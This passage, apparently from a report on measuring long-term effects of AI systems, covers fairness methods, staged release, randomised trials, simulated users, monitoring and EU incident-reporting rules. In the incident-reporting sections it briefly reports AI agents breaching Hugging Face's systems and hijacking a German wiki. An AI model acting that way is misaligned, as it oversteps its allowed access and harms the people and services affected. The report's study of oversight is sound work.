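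(20 × 3 × 10% + 80 × 0.5 × 5%) / 100 = 8%

If the bank requires at least 6%, the candidate appears to meet the requirement, but ELF also accounts for chance. Suppose the weighted savings rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 100 applicants, the bank can be 95% confident only that the average would be above 4.7%, so ELF returns "No Solution Found". With 1,000 applicants, that lower limit rises to about 7%, and ELF returns the model.

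The weights are defined only if the old model had some chance of making each decision the new one might make. A bank with a strict cut-off never lent to anyone below it, so its records contain no evidence of how loans would affect those people. The guarantee also assumes that decisions affect people as they did when the bank collected the data. If the outcome takes two years to appear, the decisions in the data are at least two years old.

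Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in American foster care, using a model that predicted who would find a full-time job. They required later outcomes for both Black and white youth to be at least as good as under the old model, and accepted a 10% chance of failure for each group. In 500 trials, every model that ELF returned met both requirements, while models from methods that enforce static fairness metrics never met both. ELF returned nothing with fewer than 1,000 records, and returned a model 91% of the time with 4,096. With 1,000 records, its models were 83% accurate, compared with over 90% for the other methods.

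However, the later outcomes in this test were synthetic. In the main experiment, each person's outcome was 0.9 times the prediction (1 for a job, 0 for none) plus random variation that did not depend on the prediction. A new model could therefore meet the requirements by predicting a job for each group at least as often as the old model did. The test shows that ELF can learn such a link between predictions and outcomes from data, but real effects on young people's lives would be much harder to estimate.

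### FairSense and simulated futures

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) needs no records of later outcomes, so developers can use it before a system exists. The developer supplies a list of possible designs, a fairness measure and a model of how decisions change the population. Where the developer is unsure how people will respond, the model can include a range of values. FairSense simulates each combination of settings repeatedly, because results vary by chance between runs, then uses regression to estimate how much each setting affects long-term fairness.

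In the lending case, the bank either maximised profit or followed equality of opportunity. Repaying a loan added 8 to 20 points to a borrower's score, and defaulting removed 16 to 40. Together with settings for the bank's caution and the way scores shifted, these choices gave 768 combinations and 6,844 simulated histories. In about 45% of the combinations, the gap in approval rates grew by more than 5 percentage points on average.

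The choice between the two lending rules explained 77% of the variation in how much the gap grew, while the number of points lost in a default explained only about 1%. A developer with these results could spend less time estimating the exact effect of a default and more time choosing the lending rule. Testing 135 well-chosen combinations gave almost the same ranking of settings as testing all 768, and took 24 minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

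The gap grew less under profit maximisation, but this does not show that profit maximisation treated the groups more equally. The measure subtracts the starting gap from the largest later gap. A lender whose gap rises from 30 points to 32 therefore gets a better result than one whose gap rises from 5 to 15, although the second lender's gap is always smaller.

### The assumed response

Both methods depend on how people respond to decisions. ELF assumes that they will respond as they did in the past, and FairSense can explore only the responses that the developer included. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) uses estimated responses to find a single policy that leads to a chosen fair state from any starting population. Like ELF, it assumes that the responses stay constant.

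Suppose a policy aims for a 50% qualification rate, based on estimates that 80% of qualified people stay qualified each year and 20% of unqualified people become qualified. If a recession cuts the 20% to 10%, the same policy leads to a qualification rate of 33%.

She and her colleagues did not check their simulations against real outcomes, and they point out that trying every configuration on real people would be ethically questionable. They suggest collecting data after deployment and updating the population model if its predictions are wrong.

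### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a new system to a small group, measures what happens, and expands access only if the results stay within limits set beforehand. If the developer chooses the first group at random, everyone still using the old version can serve as a comparison. A staged release can reveal problems that depend on real users, before most people have the system.

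OpenAI first tried its April 2025 GPT-4o update on a small group of users, in the A/B test described earlier, but had no rule that expert testers' doubts would halt the release. Such a rule might have limited the problem to the users in that test.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for the most advanced AI models, lists staged access as one possible safeguard. A company might start with vetted users and let in more people as monitoring results arrive. Companies that follow the code also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold. If a risk becomes unacceptable, they have to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

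A small first stage can miss a rare failure. If a system seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, a stage with 100,000 users has a 37% chance of producing no cases in its first week. Frequent checks can raise false alarms. If a developer tests 20 separate weekly batches and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Lowering the chance per batch to 0.25% keeps the overall chance below 5% but makes real problems harder to detect.

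Some effects also depend on scale. If ten banks may come to use the same model and make the same errors, a trial at one bank will not show how many people all ten would refuse.

### Randomised trials over weeks or months

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to different versions of a system, or to no system, and measure them again later. This can detect gradual changes in skills, habits or attachment, and a difference between the groups is good evidence that the system caused it. A 2025 example is the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, which had 2,028 participants.

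Such trials need many people because the effects are often small. If d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations, a trial with a 95% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level needs roughly:

People per group = 26 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 650 people per group, and detecting an effect half that size requires 2,600. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that trials of dangerous capabilities have at least a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

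They also warn against treating a non-significant result as proof of safety. Suppose a trial estimates that a model makes people 1.3 times as good at a harmful task, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 2.1. The result is not significant, but the true figure could still be 2. To claim the model is safe, the researchers would have to set a limit in advance, say 1.5, and show that the whole interval lies below it.

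Trials of harmful tasks need safe substitutes, and success at a substitute may not predict success at the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose first testing whether results on one safe task predict results on similar ones. Large trials are also slow, and people who drop out can distort the results, especially if they leave because the system served them badly.

### Simulated users and agents

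Simulated users and agents can go through months of interaction in hours. The tester chooses a starting population and rules for how its members remember and respond, then records how behaviour changes from round to round. This can reveal feedback that grows, fades or oscillates, without exposing anyone to harm. Two examples from 2026 are Palit and colleagues' Eutopia, with 24,000 simulated loan applicants, and Vaid's networks of 256 coding agents.

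Eutopia's applicants follow rules that its designers wrote, and a language model that plays a lonely teenager is only a substitute for a real person, however convincing its messages are. Vaid's networks need fewer assumptions about behaviour because they contain the same AI models that companies deploy.

A tester can check simulated users by fitting them to the first four weeks of a real trial and using them to predict the next four. If the simulation predicts a 10% rise in daily use and real use falls by 10%, testers have little reason to trust its forecast for a whole year. An accurate prediction for the second month is still only modest evidence that the simulation will be accurate for the twelfth.

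### Monitoring real use

A developer can monitor a deployed system by classifying samples of real conversations and tracking how the results change. A 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues applied this method to 1.5 million Claude conversations. Monitoring can reveal new uses and growing problems that test designers did not anticipate, but without a comparison group it does not reliably show what caused them.

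*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes looking for psychological risk factors with a classifier that examines only the chatbot's replies, not users' messages, to limit the use of private data. A flagged reply does not show that anyone came to harm, and the paper warns developers not to judge individual users by it. It also warns that a classifier's calibration may not carry over from test data to live conversations.

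An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 0.1% of replies are risky, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million replies, it flags 900 risky ones and 9,990 harmless ones. The developer can correct for the false alarms:

Estimated share = (share flagged − 1%) / (90% − 1%)

This gives the right answer, 0.1%. If people then start discussing new topics and the false-alarm rate rises to 1.5%, the formula gives 0.66%. The developer would see risk rise more than sixfold, although the replies were no riskier than before.

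Manually checking a random sample of the replies would reveal the error, but the checkers would have to read private conversations. Another approach is to study summaries of large groups of conversations, as Anthropic's Clio tool does. Summaries can still contain private details, and *CanaryBench* (2026) stress-tests for such leaks.

### Incident reporting

An incident report describes a particular event, such as a break-in by an AI agent, and its likely causes. Reports can reveal rare and severe failures that a trial would be too small to catch. They are much less useful for gradual harm. For instance, if doctors who have come to rely on AI find fewer growths, there may be no single event to report.

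The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of incidents. If companies report 10 of 100 incidents one year and 20 of 80 the next, reports double even though incidents fall by a fifth.

Information about an AI security incident can depend heavily on voluntary disclosure. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had caused the breach during an internal test.

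### The EU's rules

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU requirement applies to models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Under the EU AI Act's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the models' use, and must track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay.

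These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A senior EU official said the office has asked companies how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report.

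The code of practice gives more detail. Companies that sign it agree to monitor their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback, analysing usage records in ways that protect privacy or watching public forums for patterns of use. Companies that don't follow the code have to show that they comply in another adequate way. The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report:

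| Serious incident involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring may have no deadline to meet. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

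The rules are unclear in some cases. OpenAI filed a report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, but nobody has shown that this caused measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that no deadline clearly applies to such cases. It adds that the duties begin when a company places a model on the market, but OpenAI said an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

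In another case, known as RubyGems, OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article notes that the law does not make clear how severe an incident has to be to require a report.

### Costs and objections

Trials, staged releases and monitoring all involve real people and may harm some of them. This is a strong reason not to use them where the risks are catastrophic, and to test in isolation first. For milder risks, the alternative is often to release the system to everyone at once, which exposes more people and makes the effects harder to measure. A trial with informed consent and a stopping rule may then be safer.

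Comparison groups are also hard to keep. Once nearly everyone uses chatbots, the few who do not are likely to differ from users in other ways. A developer can create a temporary comparison group by randomising when each group gets a product. If a randomly chosen half of a country's schools get it in January and the rest in September, researchers can compare the two halves for eight months, but this comparison cannot show the effects of two years of use.

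Developers hold most of the data on real use and can decide what to publish. The EU code requires them to give some independent evaluators free access to their models and bars them from delaying publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. But it does not specify access to users' conversations.

Researchers can get conversations from users instead. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), people agreed to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories for payment, and the researchers received the histories without names. No AI developer controlled which histories the researchers saw, although people willing to sell their conversations may not be typical users.

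Long studies may also find harm too late to prevent it. An early measurement can help if it predicts the later outcome, but unless testers check that it does, they have only replaced one snapshot test with another.

### A plan for an AI tutor

Suppose a company wants to sell schools an AI tutor that helps 14-year-olds with mathematics homework. The company worries that students will finish more homework but learn less, as happened in the study of unrestricted AI help described earlier.

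**Snapshot test.** Before any student uses the tutor, the company runs 600 scripted conversations. Some students in the scripts make common mistakes, some demand the answer and some mention distress. The test records errors, unsafe replies and how often the tutor gives a full solution before the student has tried, but it cannot measure what students learn. If the tutor gives no unsafe replies, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 200 conversations like these would contain one.

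**Delayed outcome.** The main outcome is the score on a 100-point exam that students take without AI at the end of the school year. After six weeks, they take a shorter test without AI, also out of 100. The company has already checked in a smaller pilot that this test predicts exam scores.

**Comparison group.** The company recruits 80 schools with 50 students each and gives the tutor to 40 of the schools, chosen at random. The other schools use their ordinary homework software and get the tutor a year later if the results are good. Randomising whole schools stops students from sharing the tutor with classmates in the comparison group.

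This choice makes the trial less precise, because students in the same school tend to get similar scores. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools, each group of 2,000 students provides only as much information as:

2,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 339 independent students

**Stopping rule.** The company suspends the tutor if its students score at least 2 points lower on the six-week test than students in the comparison schools. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the rule works as follows:

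| True effect of the tutor after six weeks | Chance that the company suspends it |
|---|---|
| No effect | 4% |
| Loss of 1 point | 19% |
| Loss of 3 points | 81% |
| Loss of 5 points | Over 99% |

The company accepts a small risk of stopping a harmless product in return for a good chance of catching a serious loss early. It also suspends the tutor after any reply that encourages self-harm, without waiting for a statistical result.

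The analysis has to include every student in the 40 schools, even those who stop using the tutor. Suppose 1,200 students keep using it and average 72 on the final exam, while 800 stop and average 60. Together they average 67.2. If students in the comparison schools average 68, an analysis of only those who kept using the tutor would show a 4-point lead, even though the schools that received the tutor are 0.8 points behind overall.

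One school year still does not cover the full feedback loop, because the company may train the tutor's next version on students' ratings. When that version is ready, the company could move a random half of the tutor schools to it and keep the rest on the original. If students rate quick answers highly, the new version may give more of them, and unaided scores may fall. The test should also include new students, since those who have used the tutor for a year may respond differently.

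The legal duties would depend on how schools use the tutor. The provider of the underlying general-purpose model would have to report serious incidents if the model counts as a systemic risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists educational systems as high-risk if they may determine a person's access to education or career, such as systems that score exams. A tutor that only helps with homework may not fit that description, but it might come under the high-risk rules if a school used its scores to decide who could take advanced courses.
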